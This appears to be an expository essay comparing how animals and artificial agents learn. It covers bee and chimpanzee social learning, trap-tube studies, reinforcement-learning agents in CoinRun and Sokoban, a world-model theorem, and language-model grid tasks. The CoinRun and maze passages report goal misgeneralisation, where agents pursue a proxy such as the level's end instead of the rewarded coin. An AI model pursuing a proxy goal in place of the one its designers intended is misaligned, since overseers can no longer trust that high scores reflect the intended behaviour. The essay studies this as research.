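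The demonstrator's technique seems to have affected whether the observer learned to open the box. Some demonstrators pushed the blue tab, went round and then pushed the red one, while others squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. All five successful observers were among the ten paired with squeezers. Observers often followed so closely that their antennae touched the demonstrator, and one that followed a squeezer made the same loops around the red tab. Bridges and colleagues point out that such a bee could reproduce the movement without imitating it in the usual sense. It had already walked the route itself just before the lid uncovered the sugar, so it could have learned to repeat the route through ordinary associative learning. Successful observers tended to follow for longer, but with so few bees the difference could be due to chance.

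In Kowatek's *Bumblebees show each other how to solve complex puzzles*, the biologist Elisa Bandini objected that untaught bees might have solved the box alone if they too had received the extra reward. This is a fair objection to the claim in the study's title, because the demonstrators learned both steps from rewards, without watching another bee. An individual bee can therefore learn the behaviour with help. But the five observers never got sugar for pushing the blue tab, so the objection does not explain how they learned. Nityananda (2024) reviewed research on how bees learn from one another and argued that simple mechanisms can produce complex-looking results, which fits the way these bees followed their demonstrators.

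### Chimpanzees and a drawer

Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, studied two groups totalling 66 chimpanzees in forested enclosures at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from the puzzle box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open against a spring, put the ball into a hole in the drawer and let the drawer close.

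The box stood in each enclosure for three months with about 75 balls around it, and no chimpanzee worked it. Each group once broke off the lid and took the peanuts, so they did want the food. The boxes stayed for eight more months, and the keepers, who checked them only occasionally, never found a ball inside. The experimenters then trained one female from each group in eight sessions of about 20 minutes, with hints from a person, and returned her to the group. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned to work the box.

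Each of the 14 had been close to a successful chimpanzee at least nine times before its own first success. The researchers compared the order in which the animals learned with the record of who had watched whom. The more solutions a chimpanzee had seen, the sooner it learned. At the lower end of the estimate, ten observations made learning 5.6 times faster. The estimate of the share of learning that was social was much less precise, ranging from 18.5 to 100 per cent. Watching was not enough for every chimpanzee. Rachel solved the problem after seeing nine solutions and went on to solve it 926 times, while Renate saw 406 solutions and never solved it.

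The study has some weaknesses. The researchers lost their recordings of hundreds of early attempts in a theft. Keen chimpanzees may also have spent more time near the box, and so have both seen more and tried harder. Between the two phases, the box moved to the mesh of the indoor quarters, where a person supplied the peanuts, and no group had this new arrangement without a trained chimpanzee. Still, after eleven months of failure, it is very unlikely that 14 animals found the solution alone within two months of a trained one arriving.

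Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open what the chimpanzees learned from the demonstrations. There was only one way to work the box, so they could not compare methods. A chimpanzee may have copied the sequence of movements, or it may have seen that a ball in the drawer brings peanuts and used its own movements to get it there. The result also doesn't show that chimpanzees can learn any skill by watching. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, a 2023 study at the same sanctuary, reports that four chimpanzees failed under six kinds of demonstration. In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics*, Van Leeuwen described his result as "only one study".

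### Whether the copier knows why the steps work

The 2024 experiments are good evidence that information passed from one animal to another, because animals with the same box and far more time had failed without a demonstrator. But a bee can learn to push the blue tab and then the red one without representing that the blue tab blocks the red one. Even the trained demonstrators often pushed at the blocked red tab before pushing the blue one. They may have been testing whether the red tab would move, or the sugar behind it may have attracted them.

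An experimenter could find out more by giving a successful observer a box with the blue tab already out of the way. A bee that knows what the blue tab does should go straight to the red one, while a bee that has only learned the sequence should look for the blue tab first. The equivalent test for the chimpanzees would use a drawer that already has a ball in it. A network trained on records of what people did raises the same question, since the people may have understood steps that the network only reproduces.

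Bumblebees' behaviour with strings is a reason not to assume that an animal that solves a task understands how the solution works. After training, bees can choose a string attached to a reward over one with a gap in it. *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks indicate means-end comprehension?* (2024) found that untrained bees showed no such preference, and that trained bees chose by matching what they saw to an image they had learned.

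## The trap tube: monkeys, apes, birds and human adults

A bee that pulls the unbroken string may know nothing about why the broken one fails. Psychologists often look for that kind of knowledge in monkeys, apes and birds with the trap tube, a clear horizontal tube with food inside and a hole in its floor. A closed container, the trap, sits under the hole. The animal pushes the food with a stick. If it inserts the stick at the correct end, the food slides away from the hole and out of the tube; otherwise, the food drops into the trap. The hole, the food and the stick are all in view, unlike the mechanisms of some of Thorndike's boxes.

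### Turning the trap upside down

Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994), in *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, tested four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube. Over 140 trials each, three never did better than chance. The fourth, Rb, improved and was right in 95 per cent of her last 60 trials.

The experimenters then turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and could not catch anything. Pushing from either end would now work, but Rb still inserted the stick at the end farther from the food. Visalberghi and Limongelli concluded that she was following a rule about distance and did not take into account what her pushing did to the food.

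The American psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleague James Reaux got a similar result with Megan, the only one of their chimpanzees to solve the task. When the trap was inverted, which made it harmless, she still chose the end of the tube farther from the food in 39 of 40 trials. They reasoned that an animal that knew how the trap worked would have no reason to avoid it in this position, so Megan must have been following a rule about the trap's position or appearance.

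The experimenters got better evidence about Rb by moving the trap away from the middle of the tube, which meant that the end farther from the food could be the wrong one. Rb kept to her rule of using that end and got the food in only 20 per cent of trials, which is hard to explain if she knew what the hole did.

Chimpanzees did better on this test. In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi, 1995), two of five chimpanzees solved the original task. With the trap off centre, one made a single mistake and the other made three in 30 trials. They were not relying on Rb's rule, unless they gave it up very quickly. But *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, a 2020 review, notes that they could have followed another simple rule, always pushing the food away from the trap.

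| What guides the animal | Trap in the middle | Trap off centre | Trap inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use the end farther from the food" | Gets the food | Loses the food | Keeps using that end |
| "Push the food away from the trap" | Gets the food | Gets the food | Keeps pushing away from the trap |
| Knowing that food falls through a hole beneath it | Gets the food | Gets the food | Could use either end |

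### Students who behaved like Megan

In 2005 Francisco Silva and two colleagues gave similar tubes to ten university students, with chocolates as the food. The students avoided the working traps every time they could. When the traps were inverted and the chocolate lay nearer one end, they inserted the stick at the end farther from it in 36 of 40 trials. This doesn't show that they failed to understand how traps work.

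The students did much the same when the tube had no trap, and they had no preference between the ends when the chocolate lay in the middle. They seem to have chosen the shorter push and paid little attention to the harmless trap. Megan may also have chosen the shorter push, because in her tube it was the one away from the trap.

In another experiment, people did avoid a harmless hole. Silva's group showed 19 students two drawings of a table with two rakes, each of which could pull in some food. One side of the table had a hole, but not in the food's path. Fifteen students chose the side without the hole in one drawing, and 16 did in the other. Most explained that the food was less likely to be lost there, so they avoided the hole because they knew what holes do.

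Avoiding the hole is sensible even when the trap is inverted. Suppose the food is worth *v*, and the agent thinks it will fall into the hole with probability *p*. Pulling the food out on the side with the hole is worth (1 − *p*)*v* on average, while pulling it out on the other side is worth *v*. An agent with any doubt therefore does better by avoiding the hole, and an agent with no doubt loses nothing by doing so. This makes the inverted trap a poor control, because an animal that follows a simple rule and one that understands the trap may both avoid the hole.

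An animal that stops avoiding the inverted trap is also hard to interpret. It may know that the trap is harmless. Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, point out that it may instead have learned a very specific visual cue, which the inversion removed, and so be guessing.

Silva's group also described early results from two cats on a trap table. One was still at chance after more than 200 trials. The other chose correctly almost every time after the first ten trials, and used both sides equally once the hole was harmless. The reasoning applied to Megan would imply that this cat understood traps better than she did, but Silva's group thought it more likely that the reasoning was flawed.

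### Removing the stick

Failures on the original task are ambiguous too, because pushing food away with a stick is awkward for an ape. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call used a tube wide enough for apes to rake the food towards themselves, and nine of the ten apes preferred raking. Only three solved the task, taking an average of 44 trials, and all three stopped avoiding the trap when it was inverted.

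Apes did better on the trap table when they could decide where to put the tool. With two rakes already in place, as in Povinelli's version, they chose at chance in the first ten trials. When they had one tool and could place it themselves, 80 per cent raked from the correct side on their first trial. They could hardly have learned this from rewards during the test, although they may have learned about holes elsewhere.

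Seed and colleagues describe a box with holes that let chimpanzees move the food with their fingers. All eight chimpanzees solved it, in an average of 66 trials. Voelter and Call, in *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, also cite evidence that apes do much better on trap tasks when they don't need a tool. Using a tool may take up attention that an ape needs for the trap.

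Children's results also vary between versions of the task. In Horner and Whiten (2007), three- and four-year-olds found the trap tube difficult, while five- and six-year-olds mastered it. But all eight children aged three and a half solved the box that Seed and colleagues used. A three-year-old's failure with the tube is therefore poor evidence that the child doesn't know what a hole does.

### Rooks and a tube with two traps

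*Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (2006), by Amanda Seed and three colleagues, replaced the inverted trap with a test in which a bird that chose wrongly lost its food. The tube had two traps, and the bird had to pull the food over one of them. Some traps had a black disc at the bottom, so food fell in and stayed there. Others had the disc at the top, so food slid across it. The rest had no disc, so food fell straight through.

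| Version | The two traps | The tube | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disc at the bottom; disc at the top | Raised, with open ends | Disc at the top |
| B | Disc at the bottom; no disc | Raised, with open ends | No disc |
| C | Disc at the top; no disc | Ends plugged | No disc |
| D | Disc at the top; no disc | Resting on the shelf | Disc at the top |

Seven of eight rooks learned to solve A or B in 30 to 140 trials and then immediately solved the other. But a bird could do this just by avoiding the trap with a disc at the bottom. That rule doesn't work in versions C and D, because neither has such a disc. C and D contain the same two traps but require opposite choices. In C the ends of the tube are plugged, so the food can come out only by falling through a trap. In D the tube sits on the shelf, so food that falls through is out of reach.

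The seven birds had 20 trials on each of these versions. Six performed at chance on both, and one female solved both. The researchers called her result "suggestive" and thought she might have used an abstract rule without understanding any unobservable force.

In a later experiment, one of eight chimpanzees passed the equivalents of C and D. The trained chimpanzees also quickly solved a new trap task that differed in size, shape, colour and material, while all but one of the untrained chimpanzees failed to solve it within 150 trials. Seed and colleagues think the trained animals had learned about properties such as solid barriers and continuous surfaces. They might also have learned something more general, such as to inspect the apparatus before moving the food.

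Seed and her colleagues also tested whether visual cues are enough. They gave 12 chimpanzees and bonobos a choice between a broken string and an unbroken one, each tied to food. Eight learned to choose the unbroken string. In another version, a lid hid the middle of the real strings, and the experimenters stuck a broken and an unbroken string on top of the lid in the same positions. None of the 12 solved this version in 100 trials, although the gap looked much the same and predicted the food just as well.

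This is good evidence that the apes were not just learning to avoid the side with a gap. But the strings on the lid were not the ones they pulled, and animals may find it harder to learn from a cue that is separate from the object they handle.

### Crows that moved from a tube to a table

*Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews a 2009 study in which Alex Taylor and his colleagues tested whether New Caledonian crows could apply what they had learned from a trap tube to a task that looked quite different. Three of six crows learned to pull food away from the hole in the tube. They still succeeded when the experimenters removed irrelevant features, such as a blue rim around the hole, and showed no preference for either end when the experimenters inverted the trap. The three then solved a trap table, where they had to avoid pulling food into a hole in a flat surface.

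The other three crows had not learned the tube task, and they failed the table task too. The successful birds may have been better at this kind of problem, or some crows may naturally avoid holes. The researchers therefore gave the table to eight more crows with no experience of the tube, and none did better than chance in 20 trials. If half of all crows could solve the table without training, the chance that all eight would fail is 1 in 256. The successful crows had probably learned something from the tube that helped them with the table.

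Great apes have shown less sign of this. Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares (2008), in *Tubes, tables and traps*, gave 20 apes a trap tube and a platform with a hole. Twelve solved the platform, eight solved the tube and five solved both. If success on the two tasks were unrelated, we would expect 4.8 apes (20 × 12/20 × 8/20) to solve both.

Povinelli and Henley (2020) object to transfer tests in general. Researchers assume that the new task looks similar enough for the animal to make sense of it, but different enough to require higher-order reasoning. Povinelli and Henley argue that there is no principled way to balance the two. The crows, for instance, could see food and a hole in both tasks, and may have learned not to pull food across a hole.

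This objection matters if the question is whether crows reason about gravity, but less if the question is whether they have act-outcome knowledge. A crow that knows it will lose food by pulling it over a hole has that knowledge, even if it doesn't know why things fall.

### What one successful bird can show

Whether luck is a plausible explanation for the successful rook depends on how many tests it passed. Suppose a bird passes a test by getting at least 15 of 20 trials right. A guessing bird will pass about 2 per cent of the time, so the chance that at least one of seven guessing birds passes is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13 per cent. A single success would therefore be weak evidence. The chance that one of the seven passes two such tests is only about 7 × 0.02² ≈ 0.3 per cent, so luck is an unlikely explanation for a bird that passes both.

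Rapid learning is harder to exclude, because the bird saw the result of each choice and had 20 trials to adjust. Counting only each animal's first trial avoids this problem, but a guess is right half the time, so researchers need many animals. In the study by Martin-Ordas and colleagues, 14 of 20 apes were right on their first trial with the platform and 12 of 20 with the tube, and neither figure is reliably better than guessing.

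Even if the successful rook did understand the traps, one success in seven is compatible with anything from under 1 per cent to nearly 60 per cent of rooks having this ability. Martin-Ordas and colleagues also describe a 2007 experiment in which three rooks solved a tube with one trap but none passed the transfer tests.

Laboratory animals also take part in many experiments. Of the 20 apes that Martin-Ordas and colleagues tested, 19 had already been in studies with traps. The researchers found no reliable benefit from this experience, but they could not tell from the one remaining ape how apes without such experience would perform.

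### Comparing mistakes

Several processes can lead an animal or machine to solve the same problem. *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes a method called signature testing. Researchers look mainly for characteristic errors, biases and other patterns in how the animal or machine processes information, and rely less on whether it solves the problem.

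Pass rates do not show how an animal solved the trap tube. Only one of six woodpecker finches solved it, and even in successful trials that bird put its tool in at both ends several times. It seems to have corrected itself as it went along, without foreseeing what each push would do.

The crows that solved the trap table failed to choose between two holes in a tube when only one hole had a base that would trap the food. Taylor concludes that they knew about food and holes but did not understand gravity, which explains why the base mattered.

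Crows that have learned to push down a platform with their beaks will drop stones on it when it is out of reach. They may know that the platform needs a strong enough push, or only that something has to touch it. Another experiment, in 2016, began with the prediction that crows would ignore an object's weight if they knew only about contact. The experimenters gave crows heavy objects that would work the platform and light ones that would not. None of the crows that solved the task preferred the heavy ones.

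In *Old ideas, new twist*, the philosopher Sepehr Razavi questions whether signature testing can overcome the stronger version of the problem that many processes can produce the same behaviour. Two processes may produce the same errors as well as the same successes, just as the students and Megan made the same error with the inverted trap.

An error may also depend on the task. In a 2019 study, New Caledonian crows judged how heavy objects were by watching them move in a breeze. The crows that dropped light objects on the platform may therefore have been able to tell that the objects were light, without knowing that weight mattered in that task.

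## Artificial agents trained by reward: games, grids and a theorem

Errors can also show what an artificial agent has learned. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a game or simulation, and training adjusts its network to make rewarded actions more likely. This is trial-and-error learning, and as with Thorndike's boxes, success may not show what was learned. An agent that earns plenty of reward may have learned something other than what its designers intended.

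### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only reward. During training, a program kept generating new levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach the coin competently.

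Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what earned it reward. An agent that dies or gets stuck fails differently, because it has lost its skills.

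The agent's score alone could have hidden the problem, because an agent that runs through a level will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small lead may just reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

In the training levels, running right also meant running to the end wall. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. Another part of the agent, the critic, had learned a different substitute for the coin. The critic estimates how much reward is coming, and training uses its estimates to improve the part that chooses actions. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to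 them.

The agent may have had the goal of getting to the right, or only a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. Moving the coin doesn't show which. A maze experiment is more informative. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it later went to that corner in new mazes even when the cheese was elsewhere. Reaching the same place by a different route each time looks more like pursuing a goal, although a large network could also have learned many local habits that lead there.

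The training levels gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level, so in a sense it did not make a mistake. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for it much more often. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But an agent can keep using a shortcut that has started to fail. The maze agent still used the corner as a guide when the cheese was only somewhere near it, and stopped only when the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

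### Signs of planning in a box-pushing puzzle

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which had learned less than its success suggested, a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban seems to have learned something its designers didn't build in. In Sokoban, the player moves around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Programs for such puzzles have often used a model of the game to search through possible moves. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) gave their network neither a model nor a search procedure. It had a memory and three layers, and processed the board three times before each move. After a billion steps of training by reward alone, it solved 99 per cent of new levels. In the same tests, a network designed to simulate possible futures solved 84 per cent, and one built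 around a standard planning method solved 56 per cent.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to think. To test the effect of time, they made the network stand still at the start of a level, and it solved considerably more puzzles. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that this benefit appeared within 70 million training steps in a retrained network. With further training, the benefit grew for hard levels but shrank for medium ones, perhaps because the network no longer needed extra time for those.

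The network's success on new levels shows that it was not using a complete table of answers like the one in Block's imagined machine. But it might have learned elaborate rules of thumb that take several rounds of processing to apply. More time would help with those too, so the behaviour does not show that the network was considering future moves.

### Reading a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside a network of this kind. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide what it does.

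They suspected that the network stored its plan square by square. For each square, they tried to read two things from the network's internal activity: the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left or right, or "never" if the move would not happen.

They used probes, simple classifiers that other researchers had already applied to networks trained on moves in the board game Othello. Each layer of the Sokoban network holds 32 numbers for each square. If *g* is this list of numbers, the probe gives each possible answer *k* a score

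*l*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*

where *w*ₖ is a list of 32 weights that the probe has learned for that answer. It then picks the answer with the highest score. With five answers, the probe has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to be solving the puzzle itself. As a control, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the board instead of the network's activity. These did far worse, so the network must have worked out much of what the other probes were reading.

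The decoded arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of processing, the paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, an obvious route appeared first but turned out to be blocked, and a longer one replaced it. Bush and colleagues also made the network wait for five moves at the start of 1,000 games. During the wait, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour steadily improved, which helps explain why extra time makes the network more successful.

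A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activity and watched what the network did. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. While it played, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activity for squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that led along it. If this activity was the network's plan, the network should now have taken the long route. For comparison, they added weights of similar size from untrained probes.

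The table shows how often the network took the long route. In some levels the route was the player's own path, and in others it was the path of a box the player pushed.

| Layer changed | Player's path, trained probe | Player's path, random weights | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

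The effect of the random weights varied greatly between sets, and some sets also sent the network the long way. Perhaps any large disturbance on the short route can divert it. But the trained weights diverted the network more often in every comparison, usually by a wide margin.

This is much better evidence of planning than the behaviour alone, because it shows that the activity the probes read also helps determine what the network does. Köhler could not change Sultan's plan directly and see whether he followed the new one. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes mostly from examples in which a route appeared and then changed.

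The probes also detected only what the network was going to do. A world model would have to predict the results of actions the network was not going to choose, and these experiments do not show whether the network had such a model.

### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can recover a world model from its choices alone.

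The proof assumes a simple world with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two acts to choose from. An act in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, *P*. The agent always sees which state it is in and does not choose at random.

A goal may be a single result, a sequence of results to reach in order, or a set of sequences of which the agent need complete only one. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent counts as general if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible, where δ is its failure rate. For example, if δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, a general agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time.

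For any such agent with *n* greater than 1, the observer can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability *P* from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose a lever delivers food with probability 0.3, which the observer does not know. The observer offers the agent two ways to succeed, both of which involve pulling the lever ten times. The agent's first move commits it to aiming for food either at most *r* times or more than *r* times.

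1. When *r* is 2, the chance of getting food more than twice is about 62 per cent, so the agent should choose "more than".
2. When *r* is 3, the chance of getting food more than three times is only about 35 per cent, so the agent should choose "at most".
3. The observer sees the agent switch at three out of ten and estimates that the lever works 30 per cent of the time.

The observer never needs to see anyone pull the lever. Deeper goals allow more pulls, which makes the estimate more precise. An agent with a higher failure rate may switch too early or too late, so the estimate is less certain.

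Suppose an agent never does worse than the best possible agent, so δ = 0, on goals up to depth 51. For an event with probability 0.5, the error is at most

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.1

so the recovered model must put the probability between 0.4 and 0.6. For an event with probability 0.01, the limit is

√(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 50) ≈ 0.02

which is twice the probability itself. The model could put this event at zero or make it three times as likely as it is. Even a perfect agent at this depth may therefore not have learned that a rare event can happen at all.

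Even an agent that often fails needs an accurate model for long goals. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals up to depth 501 has the same limit on its model's error as a perfect agent at depth 51, because (501 − 1) × (1 − 0.9) and (51 − 1) × (1 − 0) both equal 50.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

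### Whether the agent uses the model

The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can recover nothing useful about the probabilities from even a perfect agent of this kind. The agent only has to know which act is most likely to work, so it would choose the same act whether that act worked 60 or 90 per cent of the time. A cat that pulls a loop to open a door is pursuing an immediate result, so the theorem gives no reason to think the cat has a world model.

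An observer might also be able to recover a model from an agent's choices even if the agent neither has nor uses one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show that an agent plans with the model. The proof needs only a small set of either-or goals for each probability. For the lever, a machine could look up the right choice for each value of *r* in a table. An observer could work out from those choices that the lever delivers food about 30 per cent of the time, but the machine would not be predicting anything.

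Such a table quickly becomes impractical for an agent that has to handle every goal, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth (Cifuentes, 2026, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*). A real general agent must therefore store what it knows much more compactly. It could do so with a model of the world, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

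The method can also miss a model. An agent might know exactly how its world works but plan so badly that it fails to reach most of its goals. The theorem would then guarantee nothing about the agent's model, although a probe might still detect it.

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent allowed to fail half the time or more could choose at random whenever it faced an either-or goal, so its choices would give no evidence about its internal model.

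The extension also covers agents that can't fully see which state they are in, even if all the states look the same to them. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states and have no time limit, so after its first move the agent can do as well as possible by acting at random until the required events have happened. Only the first choice depends on knowledge of the world, and the agent may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know about the hidden states. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav prove a more modest result for agents that can start again from the beginning. They show that an observer can recover from such an agent a model of what the agent will observe.

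### When reward teaches an agent to keep track

The theorem assumes an agent that succeeds at many goals, but training often rewards only one. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tested whether training on a single goal teaches a network to track something it cannot see directly.

In one task, a series of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time. The network chooses about half the symbols and the rest are random. It gets a reward at the end only if the number of 1s is even. To play well, it has to remember whether the count so far is odd or even. Allchin could calculate the best possible score and use a probe to check whether the network represented the count. The same kind of network learned to report the count perfectly when he trained it on the correct answers, so it was capable of keeping track.

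Training by reward worked much less well. With a weak training method, the network did no better than random play, and the probe found almost no trace of the count, even after five times as much training. A stronger method raised the network's score to about 79 per cent of the best possible, compared with 67 per cent for random play, and the probe found only a partial representation of the count.

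Allchin then tried the stronger method on 153 new, randomly generated tasks. In 103 of them, as in the odd-even task, no symbol made the past irrelevant, so the network had to keep a running record from the start. It failed to learn the hidden state in 86 of these. In the other 50 tasks, some symbols led to the same state from different starting points, so the network often needed to remember only recent symbols. It failed in 20 of these. Allchin counted a failure when the probe achieved less than half the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state.

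A likely reason is that the final reward provides very little information for training about whether early choices were good. In the odd-even task, a single random symbol later on makes even and odd totals equally likely, whatever the network chose before.

The network got at least 85 per cent of the best possible score in 28 tasks, and the probe found the hidden state in 26 of them. A high score in these tasks was therefore fairly good evidence that the network was keeping track of the hidden state. But the tasks were small, and Allchin had excluded those in which random play scored too well.

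A low score was much less informative. In a task where the series had to end in 1000, the probe could read the state well, but the network got only 41 per cent of the best possible score. Allchin also changed the represented state in five networks trained on a similar task, to see whether their choices would change to match. In three of them the change had more effect than a random change of the same size, but in the other two it did not. A network can therefore represent the information it needs without clearly using it.

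### A language model and a useless key

A language model that fails at a task may likewise have the necessary abilities but not use them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how well models did on separate parts of a task and calculated how well they should do on the whole task if they used those abilities fully. Most models did worse than calculated. For example, many could estimate the height of a block from repeated measurements, but often took too few measurements when estimating height was only one step in building a tower.

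In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead tried to find out what a model represented and judge its behaviour against that representation. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, which had to reach a goal square on a grid of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text and reasoned before each move.

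The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. But rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no reliable difference. These transfer tests suggest that the model wasn't relying on a preferred direction or layout.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Three-quarters of its inefficient moves in this version took it towards the key.

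They suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. By comparison, an agent in one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments had learned to open chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When they gave it more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. That agent had earned rewards with keys in the same game, whereas the language model probably learned the association elsewhere.

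The model might also have taken the key as a precaution, like the students who avoided a harmless hole. Its input showed that there was no door, but the detour may have had little downside. A control could replace the key with an object not associated with doors, to see whether the model collects that too.

In another version, the grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues also ran the same grids without the key but do not report how often the model then took the route where the key had been, so the figure is weaker evidence of attraction to keys than it looks.

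Probes of the model's internal activity recovered a rough map of the grid. The best probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. A simple linear probe identified only 39.1 per cent of squares on 11-by-11 grids. Because the better probe was more complex, it is harder to tell how much of the map was already in the model and how much the probe computed.

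On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. The model may have been pursuing its goal using an inaccurate internal map. However, there are only four possible moves, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, which suggests that the probe missed some of the model's information about the grid.

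Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's internal representation of its own position or the goal's, much as Bush and colleagues had changed the Sokoban network's plan. Changing a single layer at the points in the text where the probes had found the map did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, either where the model read the grid or immediately before it answered. The model therefore may not have used the information the probes found about the grid to choose its moves.

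## Networks trained to continue sequences: Othello moves, taxi routes and planetary orbits

A network can also learn from records of what others did, without any reward. During training, it receives the start of a sequence, such as the first moves of a game, and is adjusted to assign a higher probability to the item that actually came next. Language models learn from text this way.

Training a network to continue sequences is a form of learning from demonstrations. In behaviour cloning, a common way to train robots and driving programs, a network is given examples of what an expert did in various situations and learns to do the same. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that language models fit this description. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the act, and adding the token to the text creates the next situation.

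The network's training data don't show what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. Like a bee that pushes the blue tab before the red one, the network may reproduce a useful step without representing what the step does. Its mistakes can also build up. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) mentions driving programs that slowly drift off the road. Each small error takes the car somewhere the expert never went, where the program has no demonstrations to follow.

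### The brake light on the dashboard

A copier may also learn the right act but connect it with the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a person. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network can predict braking from the light and ignore a pedestrian in front of the car. It will do well on new recordings too, because the light works the same way in them. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car doesn't stop.

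De Haan and colleagues produced this effect in five control tasks, three of them Atari games, by adding the previous action to the network's input. In the games, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings not used in training. But the networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the other networks but played worse.

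They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's driving better than one that did not, but when it drove the car, it covered only about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. Ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises details of its training examples, is an unlikely explanation because it should have worsened the predictions on new recordings.

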